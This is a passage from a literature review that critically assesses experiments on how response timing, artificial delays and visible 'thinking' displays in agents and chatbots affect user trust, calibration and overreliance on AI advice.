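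In *Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007), people retold a cartoon to the Rapport Agent, to a character that moved at random or to a person face to face. They spoke for an average of 190 seconds to the Rapport Agent, 94 to the random character and 102 to the person. But the random character never nodded, so the Rapport Agent's nods could have encouraged people to keep talking, whatever their timing. Speakers in the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt a connection or thought the listener had understood the story.

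*Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reports a second experiment that removed this weakness. Twenty-four people told a story to the Rapport Agent, and another 24 told it to a character that replayed the movements from an earlier speaker's session. The replayed nods were just as frequent but came at moments unrelated to what the new speaker was doing.

| Average rating by speakers | Nods tied to the speaker | Replayed nods |
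|---|---|---|
| "The listener and I understood each other" (0–8) | 5.35 | 4.88 |
| Rapport, ten questions (0–8) | 5.04 | 4.79 |
| Trustworthy (0–7) | 3.65 | 4.56 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and trust ratings were lower with contingency, not higher. Speakers rated the Rapport Agent significantly less trustworthy than a face-to-face human listener, who scored 4.89.

Gratch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that contingency matters, because it affected how people spoke. In 12 pairs of speakers matched on the nods they had seen, those who saw well-timed nods used 3.8 fillers such as "um" per minute, while those who saw replayed nods used 6.1. This evidence is weak because the researchers compared many features of speech, and in the full groups the difference in fillers was small (5.7 versus 6.1) and not significant. The matched speakers also said less to the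 Rapport Agent than to the replayed character, whereas people in the cartoon experiment had said more to it, so the amount people say is a doubtful measure of rapport.

Neither experiment measured reliance, and the nearest evidence is about persuasion. Gratch and colleagues cite an experiment by Bailenson and Yee in which virtual characters were more persuasive if they copied a person's head movements four seconds later. Four seconds is very slow for conversation, so the effect cannot have come from speed. However, Burleson tried similar mirroring and found no significant difference on several measures.

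### A counsellor in virtual reality and a robot that pauses

A character that uses a language model can respond to what a person says as well as to how they move. Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of response in *Listening and Mirroring*, using an AI counsellor that 20 people met in virtual reality. Each person had four short conversations about personal questions. In two of them, the counsellor reflected what the person had said, acknowledged the feeling behind it and offered support, while in the other two its replies were neutral. Separately, in half the conversations, the counsellor copied the person's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, usually two to four seconds later.

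Attuned wording raised the average empathy score from about 44 to 51. Copying the person's movements had no significant effect on empathy, and its effect on how human the counsellor seemed fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). One participant said the attuned counsellor "used specific words I used" and that this made them feel seen.

Contingency may not fully explain why the attuned wording worked. The neutral counsellor also acknowledged people's answers and asked relevant follow-up questions, so its replies depended on what people said. The attuned version was warmer, and the researchers did not match the two versions' replies for length. They also did not include a character that made the same smiles and tilts at the wrong moments, so the copying counsellor may have seemed more human just because its face and posture changed more.

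Most comments about timing were complaints. Several participants said the counsellor cut them off, and one said it "started talking while i paused to think". These interruptions made it seem unresponsive even when its wording was attuned. Gomez and colleagues measured empathy, general impressions, humanness and eeriness. They did not measure trust or reliance, and someone could find the counsellor caring but still ignore its advice.

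*Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* (Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025) looked at what people do when a machine fails to react on time. Seventeen people each played eight games of noughts and crosses against Epi, a humanoid robot that a researcher operated from behind a curtain. For two groups, Epi stopped in five of the games with its hand above the board before placing its ball. The pauses lasted four seconds for one group and ten for the other. A third group saw no pauses.

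During the pauses, people looked at Epi's face 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the game, compared with 2% to 6% at other times. The face gave no clue to what was happening. People may have searched it for an explanation, as they would with a person, though there was also little else to watch while the robot's arm was still. People who looked at the face more rated the interaction as less fluent, but how much they looked at it was not significantly related to their trust ratings.

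It is unclear whether people adapted their pace to that of the robot, Epi. Their turns lasted 4.6 seconds on average when Epi did not pause, 6.1 seconds in the group with four-second pauses and 5.3 seconds in the group with ten-second pauses. If people had been matching Epi's pace, the ten-second group should have taken the longest turns. With only five or six people in each group, Stedtler and colleagues say they can neither confirm nor reject adaptation. They measured trust as an attitude, but the game offered no advice to follow, so the study could not measure overreliance.

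### Social behaviour without belief

People can treat a machine as a social partner without believing that it understands anything. Gratch and colleagues, citing Nass and Moon (2000), note that a virtual character can influence people socially whether or not they think it represents a real person. A driver who thanks a satnav knows it is a machine. Habit may likewise lead people to speak more fluently to a nodding character or search a robot's face during a pause. If so, these reactions are not evidence of overtrust.

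The experiments with the Rapport Agent fit this objection well, since any effect of well-timed nods was on people's speech and not on how well understood they felt. The experiments are also harder to use as evidence of overtrust in machines, because Gratch and colleagues told speakers that the character was displaying a human listener's movements. Even if the ratings had clearly risen, speakers would have been rating what they had been told was a person.

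In other experiments, some people did express a belief. Pfeiffer and colleagues' volunteers said that a person was moving the eyes, but they had good reason to think that a person might be involved. Some of Johnson's adults said that the furry object wanted something, though they may not have meant it literally, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

People can over-rely on an assistant without believing that it understands anything. A user may insist that it has no understanding and still feel awkward about interrupting or questioning it when it nods attentively. If that user then accepts a wrong answer, they have over-relied on the assistant without overtrusting it, and a questionnaire about understanding would miss this. Bailenson and Yee's result makes this plausible, but it is about persuasion and doesn't show that people would follow wrong advice.

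How to prevent overtrust depends on whether belief or habit causes it. If people take well-timed nods as a sign of understanding, they should stop once they learn that the software is reacting to pitch and loudness. A habit could persist despite that knowledge, in which case telling users how the system works would do little to stop them from following its mistakes. Pfeiffer and colleagues' findings are some evidence against a fixed habit, because volunteers judged the same eye movements differently depending on what they believed about their partner.

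## The view that fast advice is followed before people judge for themselves

On this view, fast advice causes overreliance because it arrives before people have formed a judgement to compare it with. For example, a programmer starts a line of code, and her assistant suggests the rest before she has decided how to write it. The suggestion looks fine, so she accepts it. She can do this without believing that the assistant understands her program, or having any opinion of the assistant. A related worry is that people gradually stop checking a system that runs smoothly.

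### Accepting advice to save effort

*When Thinking Pays Off* presents a model in which people follow wrong advice without holding any false belief. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) starts from the fact that working out an answer takes effort. Write P_H for the chance that a person is right on her own, P_AI for the chance that the AI is right, and c for the cost of the effort as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. She does best to accept the AI's answer without thinking whenever

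P_AI > P_H − c

Suppose a right answer is worth £1 to someone, and working it out herself takes effort she values at 10p. She would be right 90% of the time, and the AI is right 85% of the time. Working it out is worth 90p − 10p = 80p to her on average, and accepting the AI's answer is worth 85p. If she knows all this and accepts every answer, her overreliance is 100%, but she does not overtrust the AI, because she knows exactly how often it is wrong.

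The model does not include timing, but timing would affect its result. Once she has worked out her own answer, she has already made the effort, so she should switch to the AI's answer only if P_AI is greater than P_H. In this example it is not. The same advice from the same AI would therefore change her decision if it came before she had thought about the problem, but not if it came after.

On this view, a delay matters only if people can form a judgement during it. Someone who needs a minute to work out a tax question will not have an answer after half a second or five seconds, so either delay should have much the same effect. On the first view, prompt replies make an assistant seem to understand, so the length of the delay should matter even for hard questions.

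### Automation complacency and automation bias

Researchers studied this kind of reliance in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Automation complacency means checking too little, as when an operator looks at a gauge every five minutes although it fails often enough to need checking every minute. Automation bias means letting an automated cue replace one's own judgement, which leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow wrong recommendations.

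Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems to where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one. An operator with three things to watch takes attention away from whichever seems to need it least, usually the automated task.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to detect any it missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

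After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability changed. Familiarity with a system therefore produced complacency only when people also had something else to do.

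The 20 minutes matter for research on AI assistants because an experiment in which people answer half a dozen questions and do nothing else will probably find little complacency, even if the same assistant would cause a lot of it over a working day. Quick, smooth responses might add to complacency by removing the pauses in which people would otherwise check, but Parasuraman and colleagues did not vary how fast the routine responded, so they did not test this.

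A run of correct answers can have a similar effect on experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

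These drops are very large, but every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so it is unclear how much those contributed. The study also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so some of the drop could come from the help that right suggestions gave.

### A drone search with instant and delayed advice

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, compared instant and delayed advice. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a drone flying over a dimly lit landscape. When an object came into view, an aiming mark appeared over it, and they had 2.5 seconds to press a button to say whether it was a target. The mark turned red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes and that they should decide for themselves.

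One AI coloured the mark immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took 900 to 1,600 milliseconds and was right 90% of the time. Each person completed three eight-minute blocks with each AI. Each block had 50 objects, 20 of which were targets.

| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI's reliability | 78% | 90% |
| People right when the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
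| People right when the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Overreliance | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| People right overall | 79.0% | 87.4% |

The last two rows follow from the ones above them. The overreliance figures may be slightly too high because they include all errors, some of which may have happened because people ran out of time rather than because they followed the AI.

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice caused "blind compliance", whereas delayed advice gave people time to form a first impression, which then conflicted with the AI's mistake. But people who followed blindly would never have been right when the advice was wrong. Suppose people copied the AI in a share c of cases and otherwise judged for themselves with accuracy q. They would be right in c + (1 − c) × q of cases where the advice was right and (1 − c) × q of cases where it was wrong. The difference is c, which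 comes to 37% with instant advice and 29% with delayed advice. On this rough estimate, people usually judged for themselves even when the advice was instant.

### Whether speed caused the difference

The instant AI was both faster and less reliable than the delayed one. The difference in reliability probably doesn't explain why people followed a larger share of the instant AI's mistakes, since people would normally follow a less reliable system less if they noticed the difference. But it does distort the overall scores. If the delayed AI had been right only 78% of the time and people had treated its advice the same way, they would have been right in 83.9% of cases instead of 87.4%.

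A bigger problem is that some people may have answered before the delayed advice appeared. They were told to respond as quickly as they could, and the advice sometimes took 1.6 of the available 2.5 seconds to appear. Suppose people were right 90% of the time without advice, and delayed advice, when they saw it, affected them exactly as instant advice did. If they gave 27% of their answers before the advice appeared, they would be right in 61% of the cases where the advice was wrong, which is what Baker and colleagues found. They would also be right in 87.9% of the cases where the advice was right, not far below the actual 90.3%.

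On that explanation, the delay protected people by keeping the advice from them, and they did not weigh it any better once they saw it. This still fits the view that early advice displaces judgement, but it fits less well with the idea that people noticed a conflict and resolved it. Baker and colleagues do not report how many answers came before the advice.

The paper also describes the blocks inconsistently. According to its description of the study design, every block had the same dim lighting and high workload, but according to its description of the procedure, blocks alternated between low and high workload in the same order for everyone. If the workload changed when the AI did, easier viewing could explain why people did better with delayed advice, including when the advice was right. A fixed order could also have favored the AI that came later, because people had already practiced.

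The results for teams are even harder to interpret, because Baker and colleagues simulated the teams. They combined the 17 participants' recorded answers afterwards in every possible group of two, four, six and eight, and weighted each answer based on response time. When the advice was wrong, the simulated teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time with instant advice and 100% with delayed advice. Adding a classifier based on participants' brain activity raised the figure for instant advice to 81.8%.

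According to the paper, people with delayed advice made different mistakes from one another, so the mistakes cancelled out. This cannot be the whole explanation. If eight people are each right 61.1% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right only about 73% of the time. The weighting may account for the rest. If it favoured quick answers, it would have favoured people who answered before the wrong advice appeared. The 11.7 million simulated decisions add little certainty, because they all come from the same 17 people.

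The reported significance tests compare ways of combining answers, not the two AIs. Each person also saw only about 15 wrong answers from the delayed AI, compared with about 33 from the instant one. The 11-point difference is therefore suggestive at best. A better experiment would give both AIs the same reliability and record which answers people gave before the advice appeared.

### Slower algorithms and better calibration

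Park and colleagues ran cleaner tests in 2019, described in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020). People did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm that was either good or bad. Different groups, some online and some in person, had algorithms of different speeds. People followed the good algorithms more, and the bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms were slower.

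This pattern means better calibration with slow algorithms, because people's reliance tracked the algorithms' quality more closely. In an invented example, people follow a fast algorithm's advice 60% of the time when it is good and 45% when it is bad, but follow a slow algorithm's advice 68% and 40% of the time. The gap between good and bad grows from 15 points to 28. Average reliance hardly changes, so a researcher who measured only the average would conclude that speed made almost no difference.

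A general liking or dislike of slow systems cannot explain this result. If people took the delay as a sign of effort, they should have followed both good and bad algorithms more, and if waiting annoyed them, they should have followed both less. Because their reliance on good and bad algorithms changed in opposite directions, they must have had some way of telling good advice from bad. The people Park interviewed described one way, saying they often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own method of estimating with the algorithm's.

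People judged whole algorithms better, but this does not show that they would catch the occasional mistake of an algorithm that is nearly always right, which is the more common problem with current assistants. People could also do the tasks themselves while they waited. Most users asking about an unfamiliar drug could not use a pause to work out their own answer and compare it with the assistant's.

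Other evidence on waiting is mixed. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found in seven studies with 1,928 people that they were less willing to rely on algorithms' predictions when these came slowly. In *Adjust for Trust*, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice did not make people with low trust any better at using it. Those people had already given a first answer, so they did not need the wait to form their own judgement before seeing the advice.

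More thinking does not always improve calibration. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject both wrong and right advice, whereas Park's participants became more selective. People in *Raising the Stakes* probably took longer when they already doubted the AI, so the extra time may not have caused the rejections.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

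If early advice displaces judgement, asking people to judge first should protect them, however fast the system responds. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

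Each trainee saw sound advice on six scenarios and misleading advice on six. The advice texts were fixed in advance and labelled as AI-generated. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class discussions but takes notes and completes the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed low engagement. One group of 72 trainees answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answers. Another group of 76 saw the advice along with the scenario, answered, and could then reconsider.

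| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the advice was sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

A further 70 trainees worked without AI. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it first did worse than this group, while those who judged first did about as well. With sound advice, both AI groups did better than the group without AI. Judging first therefore seems to have removed most of the harm of bad advice while keeping most of the benefit of good advice. Trainees who judged first also revised their answers, changing a wrong one to a right one in 19.5% of the cases with sound advice.

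If these differences are accurate, judging first lowers accuracy by one point when the advice is sound and raises it by about 16 points when the advice is misleading. Judging first then improves overall accuracy unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. But the study was too small to measure the loss precisely. When the advice was sound, the odds of being right could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 13% higher for people who judged first.

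Yan points out that the experiment does not isolate timing. People who judged first also had to produce an answer and commit to it, and either could have made them more careful. A slower assistant would give users time to commit to their own answer without requiring it, and some would look at another window while they waited.

Early advice also influences opinions on questions with no right answer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products on Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants first rated each product from its description alone, then after seeing either an AI summary of reviews or four actual reviews, and finally after seeing the other. The researchers edited each summary to make it positive or negative about the same features.

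On a five-point scale, people's attitudes moved towards the AI summary by about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews and about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. Reviews moved people about equally in either order, so a general preference for whatever comes first does not fully explain the effect. Reading a few reviews first gave people something to judge the summary by, while reading the summary first gave them less protection against the reviews. People also tended to rate the reviews as more helpful, even where the summary had influenced them more. They were not obviously wrong to be influenced less by the summary after reading reviews, since it would have given them less new information by then.

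*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less likely to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. Offering them money for accuracy made them say it more often and improved their accuracy. This fits the effort model, in which thinking is more worthwhile when the answer is more valuable. In *Raising the Stakes*, people tended to follow wrong advice more when the stakes were higher, but the difference was not significant, so this is weaker evidence against the model.

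Advice still influences people who judge for themselves first. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's estimate. They gave it more weight under time pressure, which is consistent with people relying more on advice when they have less chance to think.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) provides a counterexample from medicine. It compared doctors who consulted a diagnostic AI after forming their own hypotheses with doctors who worked alongside it throughout. The doctors who worked alongside the AI agreed with it less and were no less accurate. The groups had only five and six doctors, and all three trainees worked alongside the AI, so the groups differed in experience as well as workflow. Also, agreeing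 with an AI that is often right is not overreliance. Still, the result suggests that people can adopt the AI's opinion even after forming their own, and that they can use early advice critically if they keep working on the problem themselves.

Who goes first can also change the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which an AI gave either a first or a second opinion on a diagnosis. The researchers checked whether the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 29 cases of each kind. It did in 3% of cases when the AI worked independently and 48% when the clinician had gone first. Letting people judge first protects them from an AI's influence, but if the AI is given their judgement before it answers, its agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

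## The view that slower answers are trusted more

A delay might change how much people trust an answer even if they don't use the time to think. On this view, someone who waits ten seconds for a chatbot assumes it spent that time working on the question, and so expects a better answer. If a busy server caused the delay, or a designer added it, the extra trust has no basis.

People could easily trust slower answers and also take a prompt reply as a sign of understanding, depending on the question. A friend who takes five seconds to name her own street sounds unsure of it, but five seconds is too little time for her to read a ten-page contract before commenting on it. Brennan and Williams's listeners took quick answers as a sign of knowledge, but they were judging replies to general knowledge questions, where an answer either comes to mind or doesn't. Many requests to language models are more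 like asking for comments on a contract.

### The labor illusion

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing by the work that went into it. Efendić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge two paintings by the same artist. People thought better of whichever painting they believed had taken 18 hours than of the one they believed had taken four.

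In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) applied the idea to websites. They built a mock travel site on which 266 people searched for the same trip and received the same list of flights. Some received it at once, and the rest waited 10 to 60 seconds. During the wait, some people saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which sites the search had reached and the fares it was finding. Those who saw these details rated the value of the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

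In a second experiment, 118 people each used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose.

| Share choosing the slow site | 30-second wait | 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Slow site showed its search | 62% | 63% |
| Slow site showed only a progress bar | 42% | 23% |

Buell and Norton use the word "illusion" because the appearance of work was enough to make people value the service more. In a later experiment, the search covered either 3 or 36 sites, and the screen showed the number. Watching the search significantly affected how people valued the service, but the number of sites did not, even though people noticed it. The effect may need a fair amount of visible work, however. Watching a search of 36 sites raised the average rating from 4.47 to 5.16, while watching a search of 3 raised it from about 4.4 to 4.65, an increase that could be due to chance.

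In the first experiment, ratings tended to fall as waits grew longer. In another, people rated an instant result with no display 4.76, and the same result after 30 seconds with a progress bar 3.82. The 30-second wait scored well, at 5.13, only when people could watch the search. These experiments are good evidence that showing the work adds value, and some evidence that a silent delay does not.

These findings also concern value more than accuracy. Buell and Norton attribute the effect to gratitude. People who saw the search thought the site had tried harder, felt more grateful to the company and valued its service more. A customer can be grateful to a travel site without thinking its fares are more likely to be right.

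### Silent delays in a chatbot

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested delay with no display of work. They gave 240 American adults three writing tasks each and a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant was assigned to a group in which the first word of every reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. The software held replies back until the time was up, so a longer delay involved no extra computation. While participants waited, the screen showed a pulsing cursor and no "thinking" label.

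About half the participants did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan. The others did advice tasks, such as finding considerations missing from a memo about a job offer. Everyone then rated the replies from 1 to 7 on seven qualities.

Delay changed two of the seven ratings. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 with the two-second delay, 6.09 with nine seconds and 6.11 with 20. Average usefulness was 6.19 with two seconds and 6.44 with nine, and with 20 seconds it did not differ significantly from either. Ratings of trustworthiness and of whether the replies showed a correct understanding of the task did not change significantly. Delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted text. The type of task did affect the number of prompts, which averaged 6.2 for creation and 5.1 for advice.

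The effect on thoughtfulness is small, about a third of a standard deviation. It would barely remain statistically significant after the usual correction for testing seven ratings at once, and the effect on usefulness would not. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical wait exceeded the assigned delay by more than 20%. That margin is 0.4 seconds in the fastest group and four seconds in the slowest, so the rule probably removed more people with poor connections from the fastest group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their delays.

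Few participants clearly described the inference this view requires. Tan and colleagues asked everyone whether they had noticed a delay, and 140 said yes. Of these, 43 (18% of all participants) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 said the delay made little or no difference to them. Others may have made the inference without realizing it, but 14% of those who commented wondered instead whether something was wrong with the system or their connection. Only five people, all in the nine-second groups, described using the time to plan or reread, so few people here probably got the benefit that Park's participants got from thinking during the wait.

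The experiment supports the view that people can find a delayed reply more thoughtful without measurably trusting it more or using it differently. The unchanged trust ratings don't prove that delay has no effect on trust, however. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one, and average trust ratings were already between 5.8 and 6.2 out of 7. The copying data also can't show whether people relied too much on the replies, because nobody planted wrong answers.

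Several accounts of the study overstated its findings. The headline of *The Paradox of Speed* continues "Why Slower AI Chatbots Win User Trust", although delay had no significant effect on trust. New York University's student newspaper, WSN (2026), reported that participants consistently found slower responses "more useful and intelligent". Participants did not rate intelligence, and they did not find replies significantly more useful after 20 seconds than after two. The headline of *Faster Isn't Better*, a news item from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, also says that slower chatbots seem more intelligent. According to the column *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'* (2026), participants generally preferred the slower answers. But each participant experienced only one delay, so none of them could compare slower answers with faster ones.

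### Why a slow algorithm can seem worse

Efendić and colleagues found almost the reverse for predictions by algorithms. Across seven studies, participants judged an algorithm's slow predictions less accurate than its quick ones, but judged a person's slow predictions more accurate. In most of the studies, participants imagined a job such as forecasting sales and read that a colleague, or an algorithm called StatCast, had produced a forecast "immediately" or "after a long pause". In the third study, 486 people rated the accuracy of such forecasts from 1 to 7.

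| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness counts against an algorithm much less than it counts in favor of a colleague. About 81% of participants thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. They thought slower forecasts took more effort in both cases, but they associated more effort with greater accuracy only in the colleague's forecasts.

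Efendić and colleagues conclude that people take effort as a sign of quality only when they think the task is hard for whoever is doing it. For example, someone who spends ten minutes checking a tax return seems careful, but a pocket calculator that takes ten minutes to add two numbers seems broken, because people expect addition to be easy for it.

The dislike of slow algorithms grew with experience. In the fifth study, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches. For every match, some read that the prediction had come quickly and others read that it had come slowly. People rated the quick algorithm 0.44 points higher than the slow one on the first match and 0.78 points higher on the last.

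Response time also affected choices. In the seventh study, 200 people saw 12 football predictions, each with a time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, and picked three to bet on. They earned five pence for each correct pick. The times were assigned at random, so they contained no information about accuracy, yet 63.5% of the picks were quick predictions. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about English football, than among British participants (67.6% against 59.3%). People may rely more on timing when they have little other information.

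This is better evidence of an effect on reliance than anything in Tan and colleagues' logs, and it suggests that people rely more on faster answers. However, Efendić and colleagues' participants read about delays rather than waiting through them, and people probably pay more attention to a written time than to an ordinary pause. The football bettors could see the times when they made their picks, whereas a third of Tan and colleagues' nine-second group did not report noticing a delay.

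### Whether expected difficulty explains the conflict

The two sets of results may be compatible if effort counts only on hard tasks. People may think it easy for an algorithm to forecast sales but hard for a chatbot to improve a letter to a friend who wants to become an artist. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard their tasks seemed for an AI.

Efendić and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments with 100 people each. They told participants that a prediction was easy, because nine or ten useful facts were available, or very difficult, because there were only one or two. In both experiments, people judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when the prediction was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slow predictions less accurate in one experiment, and speed made no difference in the other. Difficulty therefore matters, but even when the researchers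 specified it, a slow response helped human predictors more than algorithms, so people must also have been responding to something else about the predictor.

The theory also doesn't explain why slowness should count against an algorithm. If people think an algorithm's effort is unrelated to its accuracy, its slow predictions should seem as good as its quick ones. Efendić and colleagues suggest that a slow algorithm may seem faulty, which fits the worries about broken connections in Tan and colleagues' experiment. In one of Efendić and colleagues' supplementary studies, though, participants who read that the predictor had average expertise judged slow predictions more accurate, even when they came from an algorithm.

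In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) paid 116 students to do tasks with an AI's advice. Some tasks called for quick, intuitive thinking and others for slow, deliberate thinking. Longer response times were associated with less aversion to the AI on both. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that effort counts only on hard tasks. If that were so, longer response times should have made the advice more welcome on the deliberate tasks and less welcome on the intuitive ones.

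This is the best support for the view that slowness raises reliance, though it doesn't establish overreliance. It is also an imperfect test of the difficulty theory, which is about how hard people think the task is for the machine. A task can be easy for people and hard for a machine, as recognising objects in photographs was for a long time.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether people have used chatbots before. In a laboratory experiment, 202 people asked a chatbot to help them find a cheaper mobile phone plan, and it replied either at once or after an average of 2.3 seconds. People who had never used a chatbot felt more human contact when it paused (3.80 out of 7, against 3.12 for instant replies), while people who had used one felt less (3.74 against 4.25). Both groups did the same task, so its actual difficulty cannot explain the reversal. A more likely explanation is that newcomers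 expected the pace of a chat with a person, while experienced users expected a machine to reply at once.

Age had a similar effect in Taiwan. Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, had 160 people talk to a companion chatbot that replied after about three seconds or after 10 to 60 seconds. Adults aged 18 to 23 were more satisfied with the quick replies, while those aged 56 to 81 preferred the slow ones. Keeping someone company is hardly a problem that takes effort to solve, so the older adults may simply have found the slower pace more comfortable. Neither this experiment nor the one on phone plans measured trust in the chatbot's answers.

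In open conversation, even a moderate delay can make a system seem less capable. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that virtual characters seemed less competent the longer they took to reply. Of 54 participants, 31 liked the characters that took 1.5 seconds best, and 33 most disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. Tan and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, seemed more thoughtful after an even longer delay of nine seconds, so no single delay can be best for all systems.

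A broader theory is that people rate a system lower when it answers more slowly or more quickly than they expect. This fits most of these results, but the fit is weak evidence because an expectation that nobody measured could explain almost any outcome. To test the theory, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how long a good answer should take, and then predict each person's ratings from that.

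### Visible thinking

While users wait, many chatbots now show a "thinking" label, a summary of the model's reasoning or the reasoning itself. This makes the wait more like Buell and Norton's visible search than Tan and colleagues' pulsing cursor. It might also give users a reason to expect that a model that takes longer is doing more.

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described a bad habit and an upsetting situation to a chatbot and received a suggestion for each. Before getting a suggestion, two groups saw a pane showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds. One group read that they would get expert guidance based on evidence, and the other read that they would get empathy. A third group saw no pane. On a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, the chatbot scored 71.6 among people promised expertise, significantly higher than the 61.7 among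 those who saw no pane. It scored 65.4 among people promised empathy, which was not significantly higher than the score with no pane.

The chatbot used the same instruction to produce its suggestions in all three groups, and a separate instruction generated the "thinking" shown in the pane. So the higher score is a response to presentation, much like the labor illusion. But it is unclear how much the five-second wait contributed, because the group without a pane did not have this wait. Also, only one of the scale's four questions was about trust, while the other three were about understanding, and ratings of competence did not differ significantly.

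Participants' comments suggest that some of them did react to how long the chatbot took to answer. One was glad that it "was taking its time to answer me seriously", while another was irritated that it took too long.

Two other experiments suggest that the amount and timing of visible reasoning matter less than whether it is shown and how confidently it is worded. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with an AI, using a crucial piece of information that they knew it lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when it was brief and 81.7% when it was extensive. If people judged the AI by its apparent effort, the extensive reasoning should have been clearly more persuasive than the brief reasoning.

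Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check facts with a chatbot that explained its answers. The explanation appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the person clicked a button. The timing had no significant effect on trust or on whether people accepted the answer, though with about 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. A single sentence about certainty at the end of the explanation had a clear effect, with people accepting 96% of the answers when it expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt.

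*Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed votes from everyday users on AI answers whose wording was fixed. Answers that appeared all at once did worse than answers that unfolded on the screen. But when congestion slowed an unfolding answer, the extra time did not detectably improve its votes. Users may have taken the unfolding text as a sign of effort, or they may have found it easier to read. To tell which, the paper proposes checking whether the advantage shrinks once users learn that software sets the pace, as it should if they are inferring effort.

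None of these experiments varied both the length of the wait before an answer and the presence of a thinking display. *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025) came closest, using the three moving dots of a typing indicator. In its first experiment, 214 students watched a video of someone booking a hotel room through a chatbot that replied at once, after five seconds or after 20 seconds. Long waits lowered satisfaction, but less so when the dots were visible. Whether a display of reasoning makes people trust slower answers more is still an open question.

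Visible work can also help users check a system. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a side chat that showed people waiting on a software agent some of the decisions it was making. In a trial with 16 people, the chat helped some participants notice that their own instructions had been too vague. They learned this from the content of the decisions, and could not have learned it from a pane that contained only claims of expertise.

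### When a longer wait means a better answer

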